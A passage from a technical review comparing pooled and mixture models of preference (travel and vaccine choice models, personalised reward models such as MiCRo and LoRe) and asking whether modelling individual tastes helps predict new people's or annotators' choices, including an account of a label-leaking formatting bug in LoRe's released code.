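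| Data and model | Average probability, panel estimates | Log score, panel estimates | Average probability, single-choice estimates | Log score, single-choice estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips, plain logit | 0.778 | −0.440 | same | same |
| Trips, mixed logit | 0.739 | −0.450 | 0.781 | −0.424 |
| Trips, latent class | 0.766 | −0.443 | 0.787 | −0.421 |
| Trips, flexible mixed logit | 0.762 | −0.437 | 0.788 | −0.417 |
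| Vaccines, nested logit | 0.336 | −1.301 | same | same |
| Vaccines, mixed logit | 0.335 | −1.284 | 0.344 | −1.280 |
| Vaccines, latent class | 0.334 | −1.290 | 0.347 | −1.292 |
| Vaccines, flexible mixed logit | 0.336 | −1.282 | 0.345 | −1.276 |

The mixed logit fits the trips 986 points better than the plain logit, or about 0.13 nats per choice, but it gives new people's actual choices an average probability of 0.739, against 0.778 for the plain logit. This measure exaggerates the loss because it favours models that put most of their probability on the most likely option. On the log score, the mixed logit is only 0.010 behind, equivalent to a geometric mean probability of 0.638 instead of 0.644, and it was behind in four of the five runs. Panel mixing therefore does little harm to predictions for new travellers, but its much better fit doesn't improve them either. For vaccines, a fit gain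 of 0.17 nats per choice shrinks to 0.017 for new people.

The same mixtures do better when Hess and van Cranenburgh estimate them on single choices. The average probability they assign to new people's choices rises in all fourteen cases, and the log score improves in twelve. The best models in the table beat their benchmarks by 0.023 nats per trip and 0.025 nats per vaccine choice. Modelling differences between people therefore helps a little in predicting a stranger's choice, provided the modeller estimates those differences for that purpose.

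### Why panel estimation did worse on the trips

In the mixed logit, each traveller has a liking for each mode that doesn't depend on travel time or cost. These likings vary much more across people when the model is estimated on whole sequences of trips (panel estimation) than on single trips. Their standard deviation is 2.7 rather than 0.02 for buses, 2.5 rather than 0.07 for rail, and 1.6 rather than 0.01 for walking. Panel estimation can't reproduce how often people stick to one mode without these large differences between people, but they make the forecasts for a stranger worse. In the vaccine data, where each person made only five training choices, the panel and single-choice estimates are mostly close.

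Chance could produce some gap between the two. To see how much, Hess and van Cranenburgh treated one run's panel estimates for the trips as the truth, generated twenty artificial datasets from them and refitted the models. Panel estimation lost 34 points on average and never more than about 46, compared with 242 on the real data from that run. Realised heterogeneity was positive in 18 of the 20 artificial datasets. So the mixed logit's assumptions must be wrong for these travellers by enough to matter for prediction.

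A direct test doesn't support the simplest version of the habit explanation. When Hess and van Cranenburgh added the person's previous choice to the mixed logit in one run, consistency fell by only about a fifth and the amount given away rose from 242 to 440 points. Other possible causes are that a person who drives to work has to drive home, that schedules and locations rule out some modes, and that the estimated times of journeys nobody made may be wrong. The assumed shape of the taste distribution also matters, since the flexible mixed logit roughly doubles the ceiling and almost eliminates the loss against a plain logit.

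### Earlier tests without a history

Choice modellers have asked this question since at least 2004, when Provencher and Bishop published a case study titled *Does accounting for preference heterogeneity improve the forecasting of a random utility model?* In 2010, Cherchi and Cirillo compared plain logit with both kinds of mixed logit on simulated data and a six-week travel diary. According to Hess and van Cranenburgh, Cherchi and Cirillo found that the panel model fitted much better but predicted no better.

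*Modeling Stated Preference for Mobility-on-Demand Transit* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2018) used 8,141 survey choices by 1,163 people at the University of Michigan. Each person chose about seven times between driving, walking, cycling and a proposed new transit system. Mixed logit fit the data better than plain logit, with an adjusted pseudo-R² (a measure of fit with a maximum of one) of 0.536 compared with 0.365. But it predicted only 63.1 per cent of held-out choices correctly, compared with 64.7 per cent for plain logit, and its error in predicting each mode's share of trips was about 50 per cent larger. Zhao, Yan and colleagues attributed the worse predictions to overfitting.

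Zhao and colleagues divided the choices at random, without regard to who made them, so nearly everyone in the test had other choices in the training data. They could therefore have made conditional forecasts, but the low accuracy suggests that they didn't. In the same test a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 85.6 per cent. It may have distinguished individuals by their walking and cycling times to work, which would have been the same in all seven of a person's choices. If so, the forest was using people's histories, although nobody had designed it to, and its 21-point lead over plain logit would largely disappear with new people.

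A much larger benchmark is weaker evidence against mixtures than its average scores suggest. In *Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2021) tested 105 models on three travel datasets. Average accuracy was 52.6 per cent for mixed logit, 54.5 for plain logit and 55.0 for nested logit. But mixed logit took so long to estimate that they trained it only on samples of 1,000 observations, while the averages for the other two models include samples of up to 100,000. On samples of 1,000, the three were about equal, with plain logit at 52.7 and nested logit at 52.6. The mixed logit also ignored which choices came from the same person and let only the constants vary, so people could differ in how much they liked a mode of travel but not in how they weighed time against cost. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a better fit to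 repeated choices by the same people carries over to new people.

In *Evaluating the predictive abilities of mixed logit models*, Krueger, Bierlaire and colleagues (2021) found that models that let tastes vary within a person did not predict significantly better than standard mixed logit, even when tastes changed a great deal and each person made many choices. These models also took at least seven times as long to estimate. Hess and van Cranenburgh report that Krueger and colleagues also found little difference between standard mixed logit and plain logit when the forecasts didn't use a person's history.

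### The same models with a history

The ranking of the models reverses when the forecaster can use a person's earlier choices. The table gives the average predicted probability of the travel mode each person chose. For people seen in training, the history is all their training trips, a median of 23. For new people, it is the three trips before the one predicted.

| Model | Seen people, no history | Seen people, with history | New people, no history | New people, after three trips |
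|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| Latent class | 0.762 | 0.825 | 0.752 | 0.791 |
| Flexible mixed logit | 0.757 | 0.855 | 0.746 | 0.809 |
| Mixed logit | 0.735 | 0.857 | 0.725 | 0.815 |

The mixed logit ranks last when it has no history of a person's choices, but first when it has one. For new people, it improves by 0.062 after one observed trip, which is more than its deficit against plain logit, and by 0.089 after three. The improvement after three trips is almost three quarters of what the model gains for people in the training data from a history of about 23 trips.

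A direct comparison of seen and new people gives the same result. Hess and van Cranenburgh took four held-out trips from each person and measured how much the mixed logit's log score improved when each forecast could use the earlier ones. The total improvement was 0.339 nats per seen person and 0.346 per new person, so a history helps about equally whether or not the modeller used that person's data in training. The improvement averages about 0.12 nats over the three trips that had an earlier one to use, more than ten times the mixed logit's deficit against plain logit.

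Some of this gain may have nothing to do with taste, because the new person's observed trips come just before the predicted one and people usually return the way they came. The vaccine survey doesn't have this problem because each task was a new combination of risks, waits and fees. In that survey, using a person's five earlier choices raised the average probability the mixed logit gave to the sixth from 0.330 to 0.465, and its log score from −1.315 to −1.080. Hess and van Cranenburgh made this forecast only for seen people. New respondents would probably have gained about as much, since the results for seen and new travellers were nearly equal.

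The latent class models gained less than the mixed logits in both datasets. In the vaccine survey they reached only 0.409, because reweighting three types can't describe an individual very closely. Most mixture reward models have only a few reward functions, so they probably resemble the latent class models in this respect. The flexible mixed logit reached 0.463 on the vaccine task, almost as high as the standard mixed logit, but its log score was worse, at −1.170. Its conditional forecasts more often gave a very low probability to the option the person chose.

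The benchmarks can't use a person's history, so the reversal shows the value of having a history and a model that can use it. A model with one set of tastes might have done as well as the mixtures if it took the person's previous choices as an input, but Hess and van Cranenburgh didn't test one.

Danaf and colleagues (2019) studied personalised recommendation, and Xie and colleagues (2020) studied toll lanes. According to Hess and van Cranenburgh's summary of both studies, forecasts improved when the models used people's earlier choices, but without those choices mixtures had no clear advantage over models without mixing.

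Market researchers often treat it as settled that modelling individuals improves prediction. Sawtooth Software, which sells programs for analysing choice surveys, says its individual-level estimates generally predict held-out choices better than latent class models do. Individual-level estimates, including those from hierarchical Bayes models, are based on each respondent's own answers. When the held-out choices come from the same respondents, the forecasts are conditional on those answers, so one would expect them to do well. For someone who has answered nothing, a hierarchical Bayes model can only average over the population, like any other mixture.

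### Where mixtures did better without a history

Mixtures have sometimes clearly beaten pooled models without using the history of the people they predicted. One case is the sixth vaccine task, which was the same for everybody and combined long waits for the free vaccines with high fees for the paid ones, at the edge of what respondents had seen before. In that task, 72 per cent chose a free vaccine. The panel mixed logit predicted 72 per cent and the nested logit 83. The typical error in the predicted shares was between 0.009 and 0.014 for the panel mixtures, between 0.019 and 0.057 for the mixtures estimated on single choices, and about 0.086 for the nested logit. In the first version of their paper, Hess and van Cranenburgh had said that mixtures without a history don't help predict market shares either.

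They don't explain the exception, but the estimates suggest a reason. In one run of the latent class model, a class with 55 per cent of respondents was several times as sensitive to the fee as another with 36 per cent. A pooled model gives everybody the same sensitivity, so it predicts that almost nobody will choose the paid vaccines once the fee is high enough. A mixture model includes some people who hardly mind paying, so it predicts that they will still choose them. The panel estimates may have done best because repeated choices show more about how much tastes vary than single choices do, which would matter most at extreme fees.

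This is one task, always presented last, so learning or fatigue could also have affected the answers. With new people and ordinary tasks, the vaccine models predicted shares about equally well, and for trips the panel mixtures were slightly worse than plain logit. The exception could still matter for reward models, because reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards responses with extreme rewards, where a pooled model may misjudge how many people would object.

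In *Predicting Actual Sales with CBC*, Orme and Heft (1999) found a similar advantage with real purchases. They asked 600 shoppers in five grocery stores to make 15 choices each between products at different prices. They then predicted the market shares in the stores' sales records, which include many customers who never took the survey. A pooled logit was wrong by 4.65 percentage points on average, a latent class model with six classes by 3.14, and separate estimates for each respondent by 2.87. They averaged the predicted choices of all respondents, much as a developer could average predictions over seen annotators to predict a new annotator's preferences.

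The evidence is limited. Orme worked for Sawtooth Software, and the test had only eight sets of prices, from periods when sales had settled. Letting the effect of price vary by brand cut the pooled logit's error to 3.92 points, and the mixtures significantly outperformed only the simplest pooled model.

Orme and Heft attribute the mixtures' success to the way shoppers switch between similar products. A plain logit assumes that a new option takes customers from all existing options in proportion to their shares. The standard illustration uses a car and a red bus. Suppose the two types from the earlier example take the bus with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A mixture and a plain logit both predict a bus share of 50 per cent. If the bus company then paints half its buses blue and nobody cares about colour, the share should stay at 50 per cent. The plain logit gives the car, the red bus and the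 blue bus a third each, so its predicted bus share rises to 67 per cent. In the mixture, the two types' probabilities of taking either bus become 0.95 and 0.18, which average to 56 per cent, closer to the correct share.

In the grocery data, offering one brand in both round and square bottles raised its predicted share by 68 per cent in the pooled logit, 25 per cent in the six-class model and 11 per cent with individual estimates. Shoppers hardly cared about bottle shape, so the smaller figures are more believable, but Orme and Heft had no sales data to check this example against.

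A mixture doesn't guarantee realistic switching between options. In *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, Chang, Narita and Saito (2026) prove when models with random tastes can approximate the choices of any population of people with consistent rankings, whichever options are on offer. In general, the number of attributes must be at least the number of options minus one. The broader claims made for mixed logit therefore rely on the modeller adding enough attributes. In sales data for four DVDs with two attributes each, a linear mixed logit could not produce half of all possible rankings, and no distribution of tastes could produce much switching between certain pairs of titles. A reward model with 4,096 features could meet the condition for up to 4,097 responses. But the theorem allows any distribution of tastes, and a mixture of three or four reward functions is far more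 restricted.

### How comparisons of text differ

A mixture's advantage with similar products requires at least three options. Annotators usually compare two responses at a time, so they have no third response to switch to. A mixture can still help across several pairs, as it does when majority preferences form a cycle. Switching would matter if a developer predicted which of several similar responses people would pick.

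In the travel and vaccine data, the same options also recur from one choice to the next. A bus is available on about nine trips in ten, so a person's past trips directly show how much they like buses, and someone who has refused to pay for a vaccine several times will probably refuse again. In response comparisons, by contrast, the first response in one comparison shares only its screen position with the first response in the next. An annotator's history helps only if the same qualities, such as length or caution, distinguish the responses in both the old comparisons and the new one. For example, three comparisons about length don't help predict whether an annotator will choose a blunt answer or a tactful one.

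Travellers also make much the same decision repeatedly, while annotators usually judge new text each time. Annotators therefore have less reason than commuters to repeat a choice out of habit, so panel estimation may distort a mixture reward model less than it distorted the mixed logit for trips. But an annotator's next choice would also be harder to predict, because much of what makes a commuter's next trip predictable is this repetition. Annotators may still have habits, such as always preferring the longer answer, but a reward model can represent this as a stable taste.

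The vaccine survey is the closer parallel to reward modelling, since every task was new and respondents had no routine to follow. But the modellers knew the nine attributes on which the vaccines differed and only had to estimate how much each person cared about them, whereas developers of reward models have no such list. A choice between two responses also reveals less than a choice among five options.

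Eldagla and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from 50 comparisons by each new annotator. A short history can't be the whole reason, because five vaccine choices were enough to improve the mixed logit's log score by 0.235 nats, though log score and accuracy are different measures. Either those annotators differed much less than people do over vaccines, or the model's features didn't capture their differences.

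## Whether the prompt or a description of the annotator can replace a history

A new annotator often has no past comparisons. The developer still has the prompt, and may also know something about the annotator, such as their age, occupation or a few sentences they have written about their values. Both could improve the first prediction.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

MiCRo uses the prompt to set the weights of a mixture. Shen and colleagues take an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters, keep it frozen and train several linear reward functions on its features. A small network called the router reads the prompt $x$ and gives reward function $k$ the weight $f_k(x)$. If $p_k(i)$ is the probability that function $k$ gives to the choice made in comparison $i$, training minimises

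$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x_i)\, p_k(i),$$

plus a term that discourages the router from putting all its weight on one function.

MiCRo's training loss contains no annotator identifiers, so minimising it maximises the likelihood of each choice taken separately. None of MiCRo's gain in fit over a pooled model therefore comes from consistency among the choices of a single annotator. Any gain that holds on new prompts should in principle extend to new annotators from the same population.

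But the limit that Saravanan and colleagues proved for anonymous comparisons also applies to the router's weights. Suppose one reward function stands for accuracy and another for originality, and the router puts 0.9 of the weight on accuracy when the prompt asks for code. We can't tell from anonymous comparisons whether nine in ten annotators always judge code by accuracy or every annotator does so nine times in ten. We also can't tell whether the people who judge code by accuracy judge stories by accuracy too.

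A pooled reward model also takes the prompt as input. If the router puts all its weight on one function for each prompt, the mixture becomes an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which a flexible enough pooled model could also learn. The mixture can represent more than such a pooled model only when the router splits its weight among several functions for the same prompt. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the pooled model is a single linear function of the frozen features, whereas MiCRo has five or ten such functions and a nonlinear router, so some of its gain may come from this extra flexibility.

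### Routing by a stated criterion

The prompt alone often doesn't show what a person wants, so MiCRo adds a second step in which the router also takes a short text about the user's intent as input. Shen and colleagues adapt the router with 50 labelled comparisons for each kind of intent. For each comparison, they multiply the current weight of function $k$ by $p_k^{1/\tau}$, rescale the weights to add up to one, and train the router to predict these weights from the prompt and the text. With $\tau = 1$, this would be Bayes' rule applied to a single comparison. They set $\tau$ to 0.001 or 0.0001, which raises each probability to the power of 1,000 or 10,000 and gives nearly all the weight to the function that fitted the comparison best. Once adapted, the router needs the text about a new user's intent but no comparisons from that user.

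Two of the datasets, HelpSteer2 and RPR, rate responses on separate attributes. HelpSteer2 has five, including helpfulness and verbosity, and RPR has nine, including scientific rigour and humour. Shen and colleagues turned the ratings on each attribute into comparisons, then pooled the comparisons without attribute labels. This gave 23,500 training comparisons from HelpSteer2 and 5,800 from RPR. They also trained on preference-700K, a large collection of public comparisons. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the test attributes.

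| Training data | Test data | Pooled | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo with stated intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3 | 76.0 | 78.3 |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9 | 78.4 | 82.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5 | 78.4 | 81.3 |
| preference-700K | RPR | 80.0 | 79.0 | 81.1 |

The 16-point gain on RPR is due in large part to a weak baseline. The pooled model trained on RPR scored only 33 per cent on scientific rigour and 42 per cent on factual accuracy, worse than guessing. A pooled model trained on preference-700K scored 80.0 per cent on the same test, two points below MiCRo's best result. One of MiCRo's ten reward functions, used alone for every attribute, averaged 77 per cent, so most of the 16 points don't require adaptation to the user. The fixed-weight mixture is also a doubtful baseline. Its RPR scores are identical to four decimal places on all nine attributes whether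 it was trained on RPR or on HelpSteer2, which suggests a copying error.

In the last two rows, the "unseen users" that Shen and colleagues describe are RPR attributes that the models had not seen in training. None of the experiments tests new human annotators. The gain in these rows is about four points with HelpSteer2 and one point with preference-700K, and one point is roughly seven of the 699 test comparisons.

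The text is also unusually informative because it states the criterion behind the label. For verbosity, it specifies an expansive, detailed response. Even so, the same reward functions scored higher when Shen and colleagues used a method called HyRe to set the weights from 16 labelled comparisons for each attribute, reaching 89.7 per cent on RPR and 78.8 on HelpSteer2.

A prompt may be better evidence of a person's preferences when that person wrote it. Someone who asks Chatbot Arena for a one-line command may well prefer short answers. But MiCRo's experiments can't test whether this helps, because they use attributes in place of annotators who wrote their own prompts.

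### Age, sex and income in the travel and vaccine data

Hess and van Cranenburgh tested describing each person by three yes-or-no facts: whether they were female, were over 60, and had a household income above £60,000. In most versions of the models, these facts changed how much a person liked each option. In one version of the latent class model, they changed only the person's probability of belonging to each class. The table gives the results for new people without a history, with the mixtures estimated on whole sequences of choices.

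| Data and model | Average probability, without facts | With facts | Log score, without facts | With facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips, plain logit | 0.778 | 0.782 | −0.440 | −0.589 |
| Trips, mixed logit | 0.739 | 0.745 | −0.450 | −0.903 |
| Trips, latent class, facts change tastes | 0.766 | 0.768 | −0.443 | −0.480 |
| Trips, latent class, facts change class shares | 0.766 | 0.767 | −0.443 | −0.447 |
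| Vaccines, nested logit | 0.336 | 0.339 | −1.301 | −1.294 |
| Vaccines, mixed logit | 0.335 | 0.337 | −1.284 | −1.279 |
| Vaccines, latent class, facts change tastes | 0.334 | 0.336 | −1.290 | −1.286 |
| Vaccines, latent class, facts change class shares | 0.334 | 0.337 | −1.290 | −1.282 |

The average probability always rose, but by at most 0.007. For comparison, using one earlier trip by a new person raised the mixed logit's average probability by 0.062. Once the models used a person's history, the three facts added at most 0.006 in either dataset.

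The gain is small, but it carries over to new people. In the vaccine data, the facts improved the nested logit's fit by 65 log-likelihood points, or about 0.0075 nats per choice, and improved its predictions for new people by 0.007 nats per choice. Mixing had improved the fit by 0.17 nats per choice, but only a tenth of that gain remained for new people. The gain from the facts carries over because a forecaster can know a person's age without having a history of their choices.

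The large drops in the log score for trips come from one of the five runs. In that run, a few new people had a combination of age, sex and income that was rare in the training data, and the models assigned probabilities below one in a million to the modes these people used. The average log score fell by 0.75 for the plain logit and 2.27 for the mixed logit in that run, and changed by about 0.01 in the other four.

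The latent class model was almost unaffected when the facts changed only the class shares. Its prediction is then an average over three classes, so it can't be more extreme than the most extreme class. The prediction has no such limit when a fact directly changes the appeal of an option. Descriptions would therefore be safer in a mixture reward model if they adjusted the weights on the reward functions, as in MiCRo's router, than if they added to the rewards.

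Rare profiles are likely in preference data as well. PRISM is unusually diverse, but *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that its participants are disproportionately young, white and educated. For the people who differ most from this majority, a model would have the least data on how descriptions relate to preferences.

### Demographic patterns or individual annotators

Language models can read a description as text, so a developer doesn't have to decide in advance how each fact affects the prediction. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps, using 147,297 ratings by 2,614 American annotators, who had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict each annotator's rating. One version received only the text.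 Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

They divided the data in two ways. When the test set contained new texts but annotators from the training data, the demographic facts improved predictions on all five tasks. The identification number improved them much more, and adding the facts to it didn't help substantially. When the test set contained new annotators, the facts barely improved the text-only model. That model was a strong baseline because it could have been trained on other annotators' ratings of the same texts, much as a pooled reward model can learn the average opinion of a response.

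To find out why the facts had helped with familiar annotators, Orlikowski and colleagues compared people who had a unique combination of age, gender, race and education with people who had a common one. The gains were largest for people with unique combinations, and there was no consistent gain for the others. A unique combination identifies one person, and the language model had learned how that person rates but little about people of that age or education in general.

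Splitting comparisons at random can make descriptions of annotators look more useful than they are. *PRISM-X* (2026) lists six facts about one PRISM participant: he is 55 to 64 years old, male, retired, vocationally educated, never married and a native speaker of English. Probably very few other participants match him on all six. If his comparisons appear in both training and test data, a model can use the description to identify him and predict from his earlier choices. The apparent gain from demographics will then come from his history.

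Other studies conflict with these results. According to Orlikowski and colleagues, Fleisig and colleagues (2023) found that demographic facts improved predictions of individual ratings, while annotators' identification numbers made them worse than using the text alone. In a study of sexism judgements, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators' attitudes to the subject mattered more than their demographics, which suggests asking annotators about the subject they will judge.

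### Profiles written from past choices

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested descriptions of people's values. A language model took some of an annotator's ratings and wrote a short account of the values that might explain them. A second model, trained on other annotators, used this account to predict the remaining ratings. Sorensen and colleagues measured how much the account improved the log score over a model given no information about the annotator, and did the same for demographic facts and for the earlier ratings themselves.

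All the test annotators were new. On the four larger datasets, the earlier ratings helped most, and the best profiles kept over 70 per cent of that benefit. Demographic facts generally helped only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. The exception was OpinionQA, a survey of Americans' opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive and demographics did better than the profiles. Few comparisons of chatbot answers depend on politics this directly. Results on another dataset, PRISM, were too noisy for a firm conclusion because it had only about 8,000 ratings.

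The profiles still require a history, because each one summarizes at least two of the annotator's ratings. The personas in *SynthesizeMe!* also require one, as do P-GenRM's descriptions when they draw on past choices. A written summary is easier for a person to inspect and correct than a list of weights.

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted annotators into a few groups, each with one shared profile, much like a latent class model. For OpinionQA and DICES, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, two groups kept more than half of the benefit of the earlier ratings, and eight groups did about as well as a separate profile for each annotator. The OpinionQA groups largely followed political ideology, so a developer could guess a new person's group from their politics. The DICES groups differed in their sensitivity to toxic language, which had almost no relation to demographics, so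 a developer would have to ask a new annotator about it or collect some ratings from them.

### Stated preferences and past questions

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people could write their own value profiles or supply them in an interview. This would require no past choices, but they did not test it with human annotators. PRISM contains descriptions that participants wrote themselves. The retired man in *PRISM-X* wrote about the importance of people working together to achieve their goals. Whether he would prefer a short answer about tax to a long one would be hard to guess from this. *Drift* (2025) warns that the profiles in PRISM may not match the preferences people showed when they judged responses, so it uses the dataset only for a qualitative assessment.

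Simulated annotators can't show whether a description can replace a history, because their choices are generated from descriptions and are therefore predictable from them. For example, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* used GPT-4o to simulate 1,500 PRISM participants from their self-reported traits, and another language model to rewrite responses to suit those traits.

A person's past questions are another possible substitute, since people who have never compared two responses may still have asked a chatbot or a forum for help. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave reward models ten earlier questions by a forum user, along with the user's explanations of them. This made the models less accurate than they were with no information about the user. Ma and colleagues then trained a language model to turn the past questions into a list of what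 the user would want from the new answer. With this list, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and were often more accurate than with no information.

In this test, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to meet a user's criteria and another to avoid them, and the users did not choose between the two. Human checkers rated the responses meant to be preferred 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the others 4.3 to 4.6. This difference in general quality may help explain why the best reward model chose correctly in 72 to 76 per cent of cases without any information about the user. The experiment shows that a model can infer some criteria from past questions, but not that these criteria predict a real person's choices.

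### What the first prediction gains

The vaccine survey gives the clearest measurement of how much a description helps predict the choices of a real person with no history. Modelling the spread of tastes in the population improved predictions more than knowing the person's age, sex and income. Adding those three facts to the nested logit improved its log score by 0.007 nats per choice. Compared with the nested logit without those facts, a flexible mixed logit estimated on single choices improved the score by 0.025 with no information about the person, and by 0.033 when it also used the three facts.

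No comparable figure exists for reward models. The closest is MiCRo's gain of one to four points over a pooled model on unfamiliar attributes, but that gain required a text stating what the user wanted. If new annotators can say what they want from the particular answer, the developer should probably use that statement. Demographic facts are a poor substitute unless the comparisons concern a subject, such as politics, on which opinions differ between demographic groups.

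## Whether reported gains for new annotators measure individual preference

LoRe reports a ten-point lead over a pooled model for new annotators on PRISM, but later papers that ran the same method on the same dataset found no lead. Individual preference can't explain a gap that appears in some papers but not others. A personalised model may also score well because the data contain an accidental clue to the answer, or because the pooled model was poorly trained.

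### Real annotators in PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM contains judgements by 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. The participants wrote the prompts and scored the competing responses, and researchers later turned the scores into comparisons. Each person supplies few comparisons. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) had an average of 22 from each of 1,232 seen annotators and between 14 and 15 from each of 139 new ones.

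PRISM annotators each asked their own questions, so two of them almost never judge the same pair of responses, and researchers have to infer where they disagree. If one person asks mostly about politics and another about cooking, the weights fitted to each may reflect what makes a good answer on that topic, which would look like a difference in individual preference. Converting scores to comparisons also discards the strength of a preference, since 71 against 70 yields the same comparison as 95 against 5 unless researchers drop the close pairs.

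Community Alignment comes from a five-country study with 15,000 participants and contains almost 200,000 preference choices. Annotators wrote some of the prompts. The researchers prepared others in advance and gave them to several annotators, which allows direct comparisons between people. Annotators' histories are also much longer than in PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues found 941 annotators with at least 100 comparisons in English. But in both datasets, one choice among several responses can produce several comparisons, so comparison counts overstate how many separate decisions a person made.

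### The faults in LoRe's released code

Eldagla and colleagues found two faults when they ran LoRe's public code. The first is in the data preparation, which stores the chosen response as a string but the rejected response as a list. In the reward model's input, the chosen response therefore appears as ordinary prose, while the rejected one includes the brackets, quotation marks and commas that Python uses to display a list. This difference appears in every comparison in both the training and test data, so a model can identify the chosen response by punctuation without learning anything about quality or taste.

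Held-out accuracy was about 98 per cent with the fault. Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses in the same way and discarded the 151 of 12,999 conversation turns that had no rejected response. Accuracy fell to about 59 per cent, no better than the base reward model. The fault had also made LoRe's shared reward functions nearly identical, because each had converged on the direction that detects a list.

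The second fault concerns the base reward model. LoRe can include a penalty that keeps its reward functions close to the direction the base model uses to score responses. The released code drops the scoring layer when it loads the base model, then uses one column of the last remaining linear layer, an internal layer of the network, as the reward direction. The penalty therefore pulled the reward functions towards a direction unrelated to reward, and any base score computed from that direction was meaningless. Eldagla and colleagues corrected this as well, and ran LoRe with the penalty switched off, the setting most favourable to LoRe.

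Eldagla and colleagues report that LoRe's developers told them privately that the data preparation fault had affected the published accuracies, but it is unclear how. The published figure for new annotators on PRISM is 71.0 per cent, far below 98. A pooled model trained on the same files should also have learned to detect the list, because the clue is the same for every annotator, but the published pooled model scored only 61.0. The fault as described would raise both models to nearly the same accuracy, so it doesn't explain the ten-point gap between them. The published results may have come from a different version of the data. Either way, the gap can't count as evidence of individual preference unless someone reproduces it on clean data.

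### Later results on PRISM

*One Adapts to Any* follows LoRe's PRISM set-up closely. It keeps 1,287 annotators with at least six conversations, puts half of them in each group, and divides each person's data equally between training and test. All the scores lie between 59.5 and 65.3 per cent, whereas every trained model should have scored close to 98 per cent if the formatting clue had remained in this data.

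The code released with *One Adapts to Any* credits LoRe but prepares PRISM with its own script. Its usage example processes the chosen and rejected responses with the same code, both as plain text. That example didn't produce the paper's data, so the paper's scores are better evidence that the clue is absent. Lee and colleagues' results on PRISM, all close to 60 per cent, show no sign of it either.

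The table gives held-out accuracy for new annotators on PRISM, in per cent.

| Results from | Pooled | LoRe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe's own paper | 61.0 | 71.0 | +10.0 |
| Lee and colleagues | 60.2 | 59.7 | −0.5 |
| *One Adapts to Any* | 64.2 | 63.1 | −1.1 |
| Rezk and colleagues | 64.5 | 56.5 | −8.0 |

The large deficit in the last row is partly due to how Rezk and colleagues trained LoRe. A variant that alternates between updating the shared functions and the personal weights scored 60.3. The best personalised method in their test was PReF, at 62.7, followed by PAL at 62.5, so no personalised method matched the pooled model's score. Rezk and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier claims to missing pooled baselines, datasets that differ from paper to paper, and released code that doesn't reproduce the published results.

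Their main results also show how much scores can depend on which comparisons are tested. To save computing time, they first tested the models on one comparison from each of the 139 new annotators. The pooled model scored 77.9 per cent on these and 64.5 per cent on the full test set, while PReF scored 74.3 and 62.7 per cent. With 139 comparisons, the sampling error alone is about four points. The error margins in the table of main results don't include this sampling error, because they describe only variation between training runs.

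### Disagreement that researchers built in

Rezk and colleagues also ran the same methods on a version of Reddit TL;DR with ten seen and 31 new annotators. These annotator counts match those in PAL's test, which used artificial preferences for longer or shorter summaries, and Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences in their version as binary and stylistic. PAL scored 87.0 per cent and LoRe 82.6, against 73.7 for the pooled model. PAL therefore beat the pooled model by 13 points on these annotators, but it trailed by two points on PRISM. The base models differed between the two datasets, but both were small, and the change in annotators seems the more likely cause of the reversal.

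Real annotators may not divide over length in this way. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that annotators preferred the response with more words in 50.8 per cent of 66,540 held-out pairs. That average would also result if half the annotators liked long answers and half disliked them. But if the model's features register length, RBD's personal terms should have been able to learn such a split, and they added nothing.

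Simulated annotators are also easier to predict than people because of how Eldagla and colleagues built their synthetic population. They rejected candidates whose tastes were too similar to those of annotators already accepted, and kept only pairs on which the annotator had a clear preference. The true reward direction therefore predicts every choice, and a perfect model would score 100 per cent. This is a sensible way to test whether a method can find preferences that exist, as they intended, but it leaves out the pairs people hesitate over, which a forecast of performance on people would need to include.

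Some benchmarks, such as Ma and colleagues', use real users but have a language model write the answers. Human checkers rated how well each answer met the user's criteria, and answers written to meet them averaged about 4.9 out of 5, compared with about 1.5 for answers written to avoid them. Few pairs of ordinary chatbot answers would differ so much on the points a particular person cares about. Even so, models without information about the user did much better than chance. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between personal criteria and what people generally want.

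Rezk and colleagues built a benchmark from researchers' abstracts and titles. At first, a language model wrote the rejected titles, and a simple linear classifier could tell them from the researchers' own by traces of machine writing. Rezk and colleagues then replaced the generated titles with real ones from similar papers. On the final version, a pooled model still chose the researcher's own title in 85.0 per cent of pairs. The best personalised method also scored 85.0 per cent, so most of these pairs can evidently be separated without knowing the individual researcher's taste.

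### Filtering for disagreement

Another approach keeps real choices but selects those where taste should matter. *SynthesizeMe!* did this for PRISM and Chatbot Arena, partly by keeping pairs on which several language-model judges disagreed. On the PRISM portion of this data, Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, used as a judge with no information about the annotator, was right 52.0 per cent of the time. Their own P-GenRM scored 65.3 per cent, which was 13 points higher than Llama but only two points higher than a pooled model trained on people's choices, which scored 63.3 per cent.

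The filter seems to have made the test hard for language-model judges but not for pooled reward models. The pooled model's 63.3 per cent is close to the 64.2 per cent that *One Adapts to Any* reports for PRISM without this filter, although differences in training make the comparison rough. If annotators' choices on the remaining pairs had differed mainly because of taste, a pooled model should have scored much lower.

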